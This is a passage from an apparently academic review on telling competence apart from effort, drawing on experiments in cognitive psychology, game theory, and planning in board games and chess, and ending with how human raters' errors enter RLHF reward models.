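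Other studies suggest that this pattern depends on the task. Theisen and colleagues combined results from 1,503 people to compare adults aged about 21 with adults aged about 70. The older adults were more cautious by 0.73 standard deviations. Their drift rate was 0.61 standard deviations lower in perceptual tasks and 0.33 lower in memory tasks, but 0.62 higher in tasks where they decided whether a string of letters was a word. A lifetime of reading may explain that advantage. The published results showed signs of a bias towards striking findings, so these numbers are uncertain.

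In *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort*, Sanches, Cryns and colleagues (2026) studied people aged 53 to 95. Drift rate fell with age when people had to recognise emotions or remember words, but did not clearly fall when they chose between money now and more money later. Sanches and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kelber and colleagues, in which drift rate declined with age among 1,800 people aged 21 to 80. A person's drift rates on different tasks were only weakly and inconsistently related, so a drift rate from one task is a poor guide to their competence at another.

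Drift rate also responds to incentives, which is the larger problem for separating competence from effort. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward for correct answers and the penalty for errors while 94 people did a task that required focused attention. When the penalty was larger, people widened their boundaries and became slower but more accurate. When the reward was larger, their drift rate rose and they narrowed their boundaries, making slightly more errors but giving more correct answers per second. Drift rate also rose with reward in *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* (2026).

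People can't acquire a skill in the moment between seeing a reward and answering, so the increase in drift rate probably comes from closer attention. Attention is a form of effort, so drift rate measures competence only if people are attending equally well. Boundary separation partly reflects how cautious a person generally is, as well as a choice about the current decision. In nearly all the datasets analysed in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control* (2025), people who were cautious on one task tended to be cautious on others. A value learner could therefore use someone's past caution to predict how much evidence they will gather next time, but should expect that amount to change when the rewards or penalties change.

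### Paying people to think another step

The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta apply the idea of costly thinking to games, where people have to reason about each other. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), a player thinks in steps. She considers what her opponent might do, then how to respond, then how her opponent would respond to that, and so on. She takes step k only if

v(k) ≥ c(k)

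where v(k) is the value of the step and c(k) its cost. The value depends on the payoffs in the game. The cost depends on the player's ability at this kind of reasoning, and it stays the same when payoffs change. Raising the payoffs can therefore make her think further without making her more able.

Alaoui and Penta tested this with a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player whose number is one below her opponent's gets 20 extra tokens, and if the numbers are equal, both get 10 extra. Someone who doesn't think about her opponent may choose 20. If she expects her opponent to choose 20, she should choose 19. If she expects him to have worked this out, she should choose 18, and the same reasoning leads down to 11.

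Suppose, for illustration, that each step is worth as much as the bonus, and that the first step costs a player 1 token, the second 4, the third 9, and so on. Suppose also that players expect their opponents to reason at least as far as they do. With a bonus of 20, she stops after four steps, because the fifth would cost 25, and she chooses 16. With a bonus of 80, she takes eight steps and chooses 12. A player for whom every step costs twice as much would choose 17 with the smaller bonus and 14 with the larger one.

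Players in the experiment tended to choose lower numbers when the bonus was 80 tokens instead of 20. They also took their opponents into account. Those in the group expected to be better at such games tended to choose higher numbers against the other group. A high number is therefore not always a sign of shallow thinking, because a player who understands the game completely may choose 19 if she expects her opponent to choose 20 without thinking ahead.

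The theory separates the cost of thinking from its value, but it does not separate competence from effort. A step can be costly because the player finds it difficult or because she dislikes thinking, and she would choose the same number in either case. The toy model has the same ambiguity between slowness and reluctance.

Evidence from other games is mixed. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which higher stakes brought people closer to the choices that game theory predicts, while Camerer and Hogarth report that average behaviour in games usually stays the same. The type of reasoning may explain some of the difference. In Alaoui and Penta's game, each step repeats one that the player already understands, so a larger bonus can lead her to take more steps. Some bargaining games require players to reason backwards from the final round, which few people do unprompted. Camerer and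 Hogarth report that higher pay did not substantially change average offers in such games, but in an experiment by Camerer and colleagues, players who received a short explanation of how to reason backwards bargained differently from those who didn't.

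## Do experts search further or judge positions better?

Larger bonuses made people think a little longer but rarely helped them find the right answer, and response times don't show what they did with the extra time. Board games allow a closer look because the players' goal is known, a computer can check their moves, and a model of search can estimate how far ahead they planned. If competence and effort are separate in real planning, practice should improve competence and a longer time limit should increase effort. In the most detailed study of this kind, players planned further ahead both with practice and with longer time limits.

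### Masters notice better moves

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than other strong players but didn't look much further ahead. They seemed to notice the good moves sooner. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had little advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Many psychologists concluded that a master's skill consists mainly of recognising familiar patterns.

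*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) still describes pattern recognition versus look-ahead search as an important debate. It is difficult to settle partly because planning depth in chess is hard to measure. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

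### A player who searches, prunes and overlooks

To get a better measure, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to search completely, but a handful of patterns is enough to describe how people judge them. The simulated player in the model values a position as

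V = w₀ × centre + Σ wᵢ × (own patternsᵢ − opponent's patternsᵢ) + noise

where "centre" measures how much closer her pieces are to the middle than her opponent's. The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row, and each weight w is how much she thinks that pattern matters. The model also scales the patterns of whoever is about to move, since that player can use them at once. She chooses a move as follows:

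1. She overlooks some patterns. Each one drops out of her judgement with a fixed probability and stays out until she has moved.
2. She values the position after each legal move and discards moves that fall too far below the best one. This is called pruning.
3. She takes the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, considers the next moves at the end of it, and prunes those too. She then revises the value of the earlier moves in that line.
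4. She stops with a fixed probability. Otherwise she extends the search again, and switches to another line if it now looks better.
5. When she stops, she plays the move with the highest value.

A player who overlooks a pattern can lose the game. If she fails to see that a square would complete four in a row, she may prune the winning move from her search.

The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters to each person's moves and summarized the parameters in three measures. Planning depth is the average length of the sequence of moves that the player thinks is best. The feature drop rate is the chance that the player overlooks a pattern. Heuristic quality is the correlation between the values the player gives positions without searching and the results of perfect play from those positions.

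When 40 people played each other, the model predicted 40.8% of their moves. An extended version also predicted how long they took over each move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model searched correlated at 0.54 with the squares they looked at. This suggests that the simulated search at least roughly resembles what people do.

### Practice brought deeper plans in less time

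Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session their ratings had risen by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. They planned about one move further ahead and overlooked patterns about five percentage points less often. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, each with a standard error of more than 10 points. Heuristic quality fell slightly, which lowered ratings by about 7 points.

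Players took slightly less time over their moves in the later sessions, and their pay didn't depend on how well they played, so the deeper planning probably didn't come from extra effort. The researchers suggest that practised players perceive the important patterns more sharply, which lets them evaluate more positions per second. In a memory test, they compared 19 people who had done the training with 19 who had never played. In one position, 84% of the trained players correctly rebuilt a three in a row, compared with 42% of the others. If the researchers are right, de Groot's masters could also be deep searchers, because someone who recognises patterns quickly can search further.

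This complicates any measure of effort based on planning depth. Effort can mean time or computation, and here the two moved in opposite directions, since practised players apparently did more computation in less time. The relation is

positions examined = seconds of thought × positions per second

Suppose planning one move further ahead requires examining three times as many positions. A player can then gain a move of depth by thinking for three times as long or by becoming three times as fast. We can't tell which from her moves alone, and the budgets inferred from chess moves have the same ambiguity. For a value learner, time is the better measure of effort because it is what the player gives up, while her speed is part of her competence.

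Players' judgement did not improve in the laboratory, perhaps because they had little left to learn. Another 1,000 people played a version of the game on their phones and started with lower heuristic quality (0.48, compared with 0.53 in the laboratory). Over 100 games, their judgement, planning depth and attention all improved. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect judgement to matter more in chess because it has many patterns that a beginner would never guess.

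All three measures depend on the model being roughly right. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, used 10.9 million games from the phone version to train and test a neural network that predicts people's moves. The probability it gave to the move a person actually made was typically about 35% higher than the search model's, so people's play contains regularities that the search model misses. Changing how the search model weighs defence closed only about a tenth of the gap. If practice teaches players patterns that the model leaves out, better judgement could appear as deeper search when the model is fitted to their moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no sign of this and got similar results from 22 versions of their model, but they accept that they can't rule it out.

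### More time helps only if there is something to find

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, as expected if depth partly reflects effort. Their heuristic quality didn't clearly change, as expected if it reflects competence. But they played no better. According to the model, this was because they also overlooked patterns more often, by about four percentage points, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

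The finding that extra time makes people less attentive is odd, and may partly result from how the model was fitted. If the fitted search is deeper but the players are no stronger, the model must include additional errors elsewhere to match their play.

Extra time did improve play in online chess. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions common on Lichess, with over 12,000 moves from each. In the easy position, a chess program picks the same move after a brief search as after a deep one. In the hard position, a deep search finds a different move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with longer time limits thought for longer, especially in the hard position, but their moves improved only in that position. Weaker players gained the most, since stronger ones found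 good moves even in the fastest games. However, players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways.

### The position predicts a blunder better than the player does

A chess player's skill and the time left on her clock only weakly predict whether she will get a particular move right. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016) checked moves against tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments between the world's strongest players.

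One study measured a position's difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that are blunders. It compared predictors on 600,000 decisions by amateurs, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Difficulty predicted blunders with 75% accuracy, the two players' ratings with 55%, and the time left with 53%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty left accuracy at 75%.

A simple formula describes how blunders increase with difficulty. Suppose that a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders, and that a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. Then

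P(blunder) = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

The best fit is a c of about 15 for amateurs and 100 for tournament players. With these values, if 10 of 20 moves are blunders, amateurs blunder 6% of the time and tournament players 1%. If 18 of the 20 are blunders, amateurs blunder 38% of the time and tournament players 8%. Tournament players therefore blunder more often in the dangerous position than amateurs do in the safer one. The model is again the Boltzmann formula, with all safe moves worth the same and all blunders equally bad. Beta times the gap in value between a safe move and a blunder is 2.7 for amateurs and 4.6 for tournament players.

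Skill still matters a great deal over a whole game, because small differences on each move add up. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Ratings also predicted blunders better when Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed. In 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, the time left with 54%, and the two together with 63%. An observer comparing people in different situations should therefore account for difficulty before inferring skill or effort.

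The ranking of the three predictors also depends on how much each one varied in the data. The analysis of time among amateurs used games with three minutes per player, and time made little difference when more than about ten seconds remained. The share of bad moves is a crude measure of difficulty, because a position may have only one safe move and still be easy if everyone sees that move, such as recapturing a piece. A better measure might have been an even stronger predictor.

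Extra time also reduced blunders by a larger proportion for higher-rated players. This seems to conflict with the Lichess result, in which weaker players gained most from longer games, but the two studies measured different things. A fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% is a larger proportional improvement than a fall from 10% to 7%, although it removes fewer errors. The Lichess result also comes from a single hard position. Both findings suggest that the benefit of an extra minute varies with skill.

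Players blundered more often on moves that took them longer, even in the same position with similar time left, presumably because they thought longest when they were unsure. In some positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. The stronger players had a forced win in these positions, so they had nothing to gain by making a mistake on purpose to set a trap. A rating averages performance over many kinds of position, so a higher-rated player can have a lower competence curve in one of them.

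### First-time players look one move ahead

Ratings and practice experiments leave out people who have never played a game before. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid, varying the board size, the number of pieces in a row that a player needs and other rules. In one study, 302 people each played a few of these games once, against another first-time player.

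The novice model in this study considers each legal move and looks no further. It adds up three quantities:

value = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of opponent's line blocked − 0.5) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

In a game that needs four in a row, making a line of three adds 8 points to a move's value, and blocking the opponent from making one adds about 5.7. Closeness to the centre adds between 1 and 2. The model gives a move that wins or stops an immediate loss a higher value than these points imply. It then picks a move with the Boltzmann formula. The expert model searches about five moves ahead and evaluates patterns across the whole board, which takes about 700 times as long as the simpler model.

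The novice model typically assigned people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did, and about twice the probability that random play did. In a mixture of the novice, expert and random models fitted to each person, the novice model had more than half the weight for 243 of the 302 players.

Comparing the two main models doesn't show whether beginners lack competence or effort, because the models differ in both judgement and search depth. A further test partly separates the two explanations. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge how fair the games would be before playing them, and compared their answers with simulated games. Making the novice model search more deeply, without giving it the expert's judgement, worsened the match. People therefore seem to plan shallowly when they imagine a new game. They might do so to save effort, or because deeper search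 is of little use to someone who can't yet judge the positions it reaches.

The expert model hasn't been tested on experts at these games, so we can infer little about how experts play from its poor fit to beginners. Search depth also seems to change during a game. Towards the end, models with deeper search fitted about as well as the novice model, perhaps because fewer moves remain to consider or because players care more about getting them right.

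These results differ strikingly from those for four-in-a-row, where the fitted planning depth was already about five moves in the first session. Those players had at least half an hour of practice in that session, and the models also count depth differently. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that their model often keeps searching after its choice of move is settled, which makes the depth estimates too high. When they added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimates fell, but players still planned more deeply as they became more skilled. Changes in fitted depth are therefore more reliable than the depth itself.

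### Some problems demand deeper plans

Search depth can also change because the problem changes. Eluchans and colleagues gave people puzzles on their phones. Players had 60 seconds to draw a path that collected every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where players had to plan a route through up to eight gems at once.

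The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight simulated planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, the planner that most often matched people's attempts best was the shallowest one that could solve those puzzles. So someone who planned one gem ahead on an easy puzzle and five on a hard one didn't necessarily care more about the hard one. Half of the puzzles paid double points, and the pattern was the same in both halves.

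Part of the match follows from the design. A planner that looks too few gems ahead can't solve the puzzle, so anyone who solves it at the first attempt will look like a deeper planner. People's choices also became more random as the required depth increased. In an analysis that allowed for this randomness, a planner that adapted its depth fitted no better than one that always planned eight gems ahead. The evidence that people adjust their depth is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

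Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, found much less adjustment. They asked 915 people to find a move that would force a win within three to five moves, and let them try out moves on a practice board. The practice board recorded part of their search directly, without a model. An efficient search program needed to examine 49 positions on the simplest board and 97,098 on the most complex. People tried 21 to 40 moves on average, with no clear relation to complexity, and their success rate fell by only a factor of two or three.

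They managed this by pruning heavily, concentrating on lines that continued from their own previous move. This narrow focus made them more likely to miss the opponent's winning moves. The participants were online workers with a reason to finish quickly, which may also have kept their searches short. But the result is compatible with adjustable planning depth. A person can look five moves ahead along one line by examining only five positions, so planning depth can rise without much change in the total amount of search.

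### Brain damage affects attention more clearly than judgement

If the parts of the search model correspond to separate abilities, an injury might impair some and spare others. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) had 18 people with brain damage and 30 healthy people of similar age play four-in-a-row. Ten of the patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, and eight had damage elsewhere. The median rating was −66 for the ventromedial patients, 34 for the other patients and 28 for the healthy group.

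The ventromedial patients overlooked patterns more often than either comparison group. They also planned less deeply than the other patients, but their planning depth did not differ statistically significantly from that of the healthy group. Their heuristic quality was not significantly worse than that of either group.

The evidence that judgement was spared is weak, because the comparisons of heuristic quality missed significance by about the same margin as the comparison of patients' planning depth with that of healthy people. With ten patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The result for overlooked patterns is much stronger. Low motivation probably doesn't explain it, since the two patient groups had similar apathy scores. A lasting tendency to overlook patterns after an injury is a limit on competence, even though the same measure changed with the time limit in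 healthy players.

### Which parts of the model are competence?

The table shows how each part of the four-in-a-row model changed with practice, which should improve competence, and with a longer time limit, which should increase effort.

| Part of the model | After practice | With more time per move | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic quality | Rose among phone users, fell slightly in the laboratory | No clear change | Competence |
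| Time spent thinking | Fell slightly in the laboratory | Rose | Effort |
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | A mixture of both |
| Feature drop rate | Fell | Rose | Neither |

Planning depth would better distinguish competence from effort if it were measured together with thinking time. If a player plans further ahead in the same time, she has probably become more competent, but if she takes longer to do it, she may only be trying harder. The positions compared have to be equally difficult, or the change in depth may reflect what they required.

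The feature drop rate is harder to classify as competence or effort. Practice and injury both changed it, as they would change a skill, but when players had more time, it moved in the opposite direction from what effort would predict. Pruning is ambiguous too, because a player may discard a move either because she has learned over years that such moves fail or because she doesn't want to make the effort to check it. Paying players more for each win would help distinguish these explanations, since oversights that disappeared as soon as the pay rose would be errors of effort.

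## How do people judge the ability and effort of others?

Researchers studying four-in-a-row had thousands of recorded moves but couldn't tell whether some oversights came from lack of skill or lack of care. Teachers, managers and parents make such judgements every day from much less evidence. These judgements matter for value learning because goal-inference models often aim to match human judgements, as SIPS did for mistaken plans in mazes. If people separate competence from effort when they explain each other's behaviour, a model meant to match their judgements should too.

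Baker (2017) contrasts two accounts of how people work out what others think and want. In one, people have an intuitive theory of how mental states cause actions, and they use it to infer mental states from actions. In the other, they rely on learned cues, such as that someone who reaches for an object wants it. Only the first account needs a model of human behaviour, so the question of whether that model includes both ability and effort applies only to the first.

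### "Can" and "trying"

In his classic *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the psychologist Fritz Heider analysed how ordinary people explain behaviour. In his account, whether someone *can* do something depends on her ability and the difficulty of the task. Whether she does it also depends on *trying*, which covers what she intends and how hard she exerts herself. In one of Heider's examples, a man rowing across a lake needs enough strength for that day's wind, and he also has to row. Heider thought that ability and trying multiply, so the man makes no progress if either is entirely missing.

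If two people achieve the same result, the one who put in less effort must have more ability, as with Xiang and Gershman's expert at half effort and novice at full effort. An observer who sees two people lift the same box should conclude that the one who lifts it easily is stronger.

Five-year-olds already use effort to judge ability. *When Success Is Surprising* (Asaba, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Zhao and colleagues in which children heard one student praised because he "never even had to work hard" and another because he "tried and tried". The children judged the first student smarter.

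After a failure, low effort protects a person's reputation for ability. In 1973 the psychologist Harold Kelley stated two general principles about how people judge causes. People give a possible cause less weight if another plausible cause is present, so they may still think a student has high ability if she fails an exam when she is tired. They give a cause more weight if the result came about despite an obstacle, so they conclude that a student who passes when she is tired must have very high ability.

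### Effort as evidence of desire

Heider's analysis doesn't explain why someone tries harder on one occasion than another. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2016) proposes that people, from a young age, expect others to choose the goals and actions that bring the largest reward after subtracting the cost. Observers can then infer rewards and costs together. Suppose a girl climbs a wall to get a toy, which costs her 3 units, but won't climb a higher wall for the same toy, which would cost her 6. The toy must be worth between 3 and 6 units to her.

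Infants seem to make a simple version of this inference. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), babies watched an agent reach two goals equally often, but with more effort for one than the other. They then expected the agent to prefer the goal that took more effort. This held whether the effort depended on the height, width or slope of the obstacle, so the babies were probably not reacting to one visual feature.

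The inference is only as accurate as the observer's estimate of the cost, which varies from person to person. Climbing a wall may cost an experienced climber 1 unit and a beginner 5, so the experienced climber's ascent is much weaker evidence of how much she wants the toy. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues therefore distinguish costs and rewards that are the same for everyone from those specific to one person. An observer who knows neither the person's cost nor her reward learns only that the reward exceeded the cost.

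### Two people and a heavy box

*Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023) presents a model that combines desire with ability, and tests it in three experiments with 249 people. In the model, observers expect others to choose how hard to try based on the reward and on their own and their partners' abilities.

In the first experiment, 50 participants followed six contests, each with two contestants who tried to lift a box. The box always weighed the same, and someone with a strength of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 was just strong enough to lift it with full effort. The contestants first tried alone for $10, then alone for $20, and finally together for $20 each. Participants judged each contestant's strength after every round and judged effort after every successful lift. They also predicted the results of the second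 and third rounds.

Changing the reward helps separate strength from effort. A contestant who fails for $10 but succeeds for $20 was strong enough the first time and must have held back. One who fails both times is probably too weak, though she may just want more than $20.

Zimmerman (2025) repeated the experiment with 50 new participants in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*. When both contestants had twice failed to lift the box alone, participants gave them on average a 43% chance of lifting it together. This is sensible, because two people with a strength of 3 can lift it together if both use most of their strength. If such contestants were equally likely to have any strength from 1 to 5, and always tried their hardest together, they would succeed 72% of the time. Participants may therefore have expected the contestants to hold back, or to be weaker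 than this calculation assumes.

Participants' estimates generally rose with the number of lifts the contestants had managed alone. Zimmerman compared three models of how partners choose their effort. In the first, they take each other into account; in the second, each decides as if alone; and in the third, they compensate for each other. Only the first model predicted both results.

The formal test was easy to pass because it checked only that the average estimate for the twice-failed pairs was above zero, and nobody could answer below zero. Zimmerman accepts that this test doesn't establish the model by itself. The results also differed from the original ones in one detail, with participants less confident about a pair when one member had lifted the box in both rounds than when she had lifted it only for $20. Because participants rated effort only after successes, the experiment can't show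 when people blame a failure on laziness. Lifting is also a simpler case than thinking, since participants knew exactly how much strength the box required.

People also use effort to decide what others deserve. Xiang, Landy and colleagues found that participants handing out bonuses for joint work based them on the recipients' willingness to exert effort (*People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*). *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, by the same researchers, reports that judgements of responsibility depend on both the effort people made and the effort they could have made. To judge how much effort someone could have made, an observer needs some idea of what that person is capable of, separate from what she did.

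### Choosing a handicap to look able

People who know that others will judge them can exploit these inferences. A student may stay up late before an exam so that tiredness will excuse a bad mark. In *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026) studied this with 400 participants and an imaginary quiz show. Contestants answer 20 questions and pass if they get at least 8 right. Before they see the questions, they can choose to have only a random 10 of their answers counted, but they still need at least 8 of those 10 to be right. Judges learn how many answers counted and whether the contestant passed. The handicap doesn't save any effort, because contestants answer all 20 questions either way.

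The handicap, which counts only 10 of a contestant's 20 answers, is a bad choice for an average contestant. Someone who gets half her answers right passes 87% of the time without it and 5% of the time with it. But someone who gets 90% right still passes 93% of the time with the handicap, and looks more impressive when she does. Someone who gets 10% right will almost certainly fail either way, and the handicap gives her an excuse.

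Participants who played contestants chose largely in line with this reasoning, taking the handicap more often when they were very good or very bad. They had first played judges who didn't know that contestants could choose, and had rated those who failed with the handicap as more competent than those who failed without it. When they judged again after playing contestants, the handicap did less to protect contestants' competence ratings.

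Such behaviour could lead a value learner to read low effort as a sign that someone cares little when she cares a lot. Someone who doesn't revise for an exam may seem not to care about it, when she cares so much about looking clever that she has prepared an excuse for doing badly.

### Good planning or good luck

When people see only one attempt, they can also mistake luck for skill. In *Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018), a doctoral thesis, participants watched animated mice search mazes for a hidden treat and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. The mice could see only part of the maze, so a mouse might search in the best order and still be unlucky, or follow a hunch and find the treat at once.

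Twelve people in a laboratory rated the mice that planned best equally highly whether or not they were lucky, and rated them above lucky guessers. Of 30 people recruited online, Kryven classified 19 as crediting good planning and 11 as crediting good outcomes, based mainly on their explanations, though three of the 11 gave explanations that were hard to interpret. The outcome group rated lucky guessers 1.55 points above mice that planned well but made some random errors, although these planners would do better over many mazes. The planning group rated the two kinds of mice about equally.

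When an animation stopped before the mouse found anything, the planning group still rated good decisions above bad ones (3.7 versus 3.4), while the outcome group's ratings showed no clear difference. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues had reported a similar division among observers.

Some people in the outcome group may have misunderstood the mouse's task, so Kryven added a quiz on the instructions to later experiments. In those experiments, people who planned less well themselves were more likely to judge by outcome, which suggests that recognising competence takes some competence. But none of these ratings separates competence from effort. A mouse that chose the wrong room might have been unable to work out the best order or might not have bothered, and either would lower its score for intelligence.

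People usually have to guess how another person reached a decision, but when they can see the process, they judge more than the result. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught 598 people a simple programming language and showed them pairs of programs that steered a robot through a maze. In some pairs, both robots made exactly the same moves and hit the same wall, but one program could have solved many more mazes than the other. People tended to prefer that program. They were judging something close to competence, since they gave credit for what a program could do in other mazes.

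### What children learn from a teacher's surprise

People can judge someone's ability by relying on a person who knows them better. In Asaba and colleagues' experiments, two students get the same maths problem right, and their teacher is surprised by John's success but not by Noah's. Noah is probably better at maths, because the teacher expected him to succeed. If both get it wrong, the student whose failure surprises her is probably the better one.

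Adults chose the student this reasoning favours 93% of the time after successes and 94% after failures. Children aged 6 to 8 showed the same pattern, but those aged 4 and 5 did not. The older children's choices reversed between success and failure, so they weren't just treating a surprised face as a good or bad sign. The pattern was much weaker when something unrelated to the student's performance surprised the teacher.

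This finding is good evidence that children can infer competence from another person's expectations, but it doesn't show that they separate competence from effort. The teacher might have expected John to fail because he rarely does his homework. The experimenters asked only who was better, so a child who thought this had no way to say so. The five-year-olds who judged the hard worker less smart are better evidence that children separate the two, because they used effort to adjust their judgment of ability.

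### Where the judgements go wrong

Observers rarely see effort directly, so they use other clues, including pay. In *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards* (Rollwage, Pannach and colleagues, 2020), pairs of participants took turns pushing a virtual ball up a ramp by pressing two keys as fast as they could. Each rated their own effort on half the trials and their partner's on the other half. They could watch the partner's ball and hear every key press. On most trials, they learned what the player had earned before rating that player's effort.

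Harder trials paid more on average, from 1.5 cents at the easiest of six levels to 6.5 cents at the hardest, but the exact amount varied at random. The researchers analysed data from 51 people, after excluding 11 whose ratings didn't rise with difficulty. Higher pay led people to rate their own effort higher, and it raised their ratings of their partners' effort even more.

Whether this is a bias depends on how well pay indicates effort. If the six levels come up equally often, about two thirds of the variation in pay reflects difficulty, so pay is a useful clue to how hard someone had to work. Rollwage and colleagues found that participants combined it with the signs of exertion in a nearly ideal way. But the rest of the variation was luck, and participants credited people who happened to earn more with work they hadn't done. Outside the laboratory, where pay may follow effort less closely,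 the same habit could cause larger errors. Participants with more conservative views gave pay more weight, perhaps because they believed more strongly that hard work leads to prosperity.

People don't always treat effort as a sign of low ability either. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes experiments in which participants rated slow, careful thinkers as smarter than quick, intuitive ones. When participants could bet on who would solve a problem, they put far more money on the careful thinker. This may be compatible with the five-year-olds' judgement, because careful thought makes success more likely when the result is still unknown, but among people who have already succeeded, the one who needed less effort is probably the more able.

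Speed should help observers tell competence from effort, as it did in the toy model and the drift-diffusion model. But Mercier (2026) found that people predicted others' arithmetic performance well but seemed to ignore how fast those others had worked. If that is typical, people have an intuitive idea of both competence and effort but neglect some of the best evidence for telling them apart.

### Explaining behaviour and producing it

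All these experiments study how people explain behaviour, and their explanations may not match its actual causes. For example, the experts in Enke and colleagues' study tended to overestimate the effect of a large bonus.

People also searched Kryven's mazes themselves, which allows a closer comparison. At each step, the most popular choice was the best one, but about half of the individual searches left the best path at some point. *Approximate planning in spatial search*, which uses similar mazes, argues that models of human planning need limited planning horizons, and that researchers should compare these models with simple rules that don't look ahead. An observer who assumes that every sensible-looking path comes from a complete plan will overestimate how far ahead people think.

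A goal-inference model that reproduces human judges' mistakes could overestimate the effort of well-paid people and the intelligence of lucky people. To find such errors, an experimenter has to compare the model's estimates with measures of skill and thinking time that don't rely on anyone's impressions.

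## Do the people who rate AI outputs err from lack of skill or lack of care?

Many developers train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better, so the training can reward raters' mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people evaluate difficult tasks poorly and that different raters can make the same mistakes. The best direct evidence, an experiment with 2,784 people, suggests that lack of skill causes the most serious errors, at least on questions with right answers. But the models that developers use to allow for raters' errors mostly can't separate lack of skill from lack of care.

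### How ratings become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

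Developers fit the reward model with the two-option Boltzmann formula, applied to the difference between the two answers' scores. They usually set beta to 1 for every rater and look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater correctly prefers the second. A rater who chose Zuma might know nothing about South African politics, or she might not have read the second answer, but the formula treats both mistakes as the same kind of random error.

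*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets beta as the raters' ability, but beta also depends on effort. Suppose a careless expert is right 90% of the time when she reads both answers, but reads only half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. She is right 70% of the time overall. A novice who reads every pair may also be right 70% of the time. If the better answer is always worth 1 unit more, both have a beta of 0.85.

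The expert might improve with better pay, more time or shorter tasks. The novice needs training or help, such as a fact-checking tool. Alternatively, the developer could give her pairs to a specialist. A developer who knows only that both have a beta of 0.85 can't tell which remedy to pay for.

### A hundred raters who are each wrong 30% of the time

Suppose 100 people rate the same pairs of answers, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority fails to pick the better answer on only about 1 pair in 45,000. If they are all wrong about the same 30% of pairs, the majority is wrong about those pairs too, and adding more people like them won't help.

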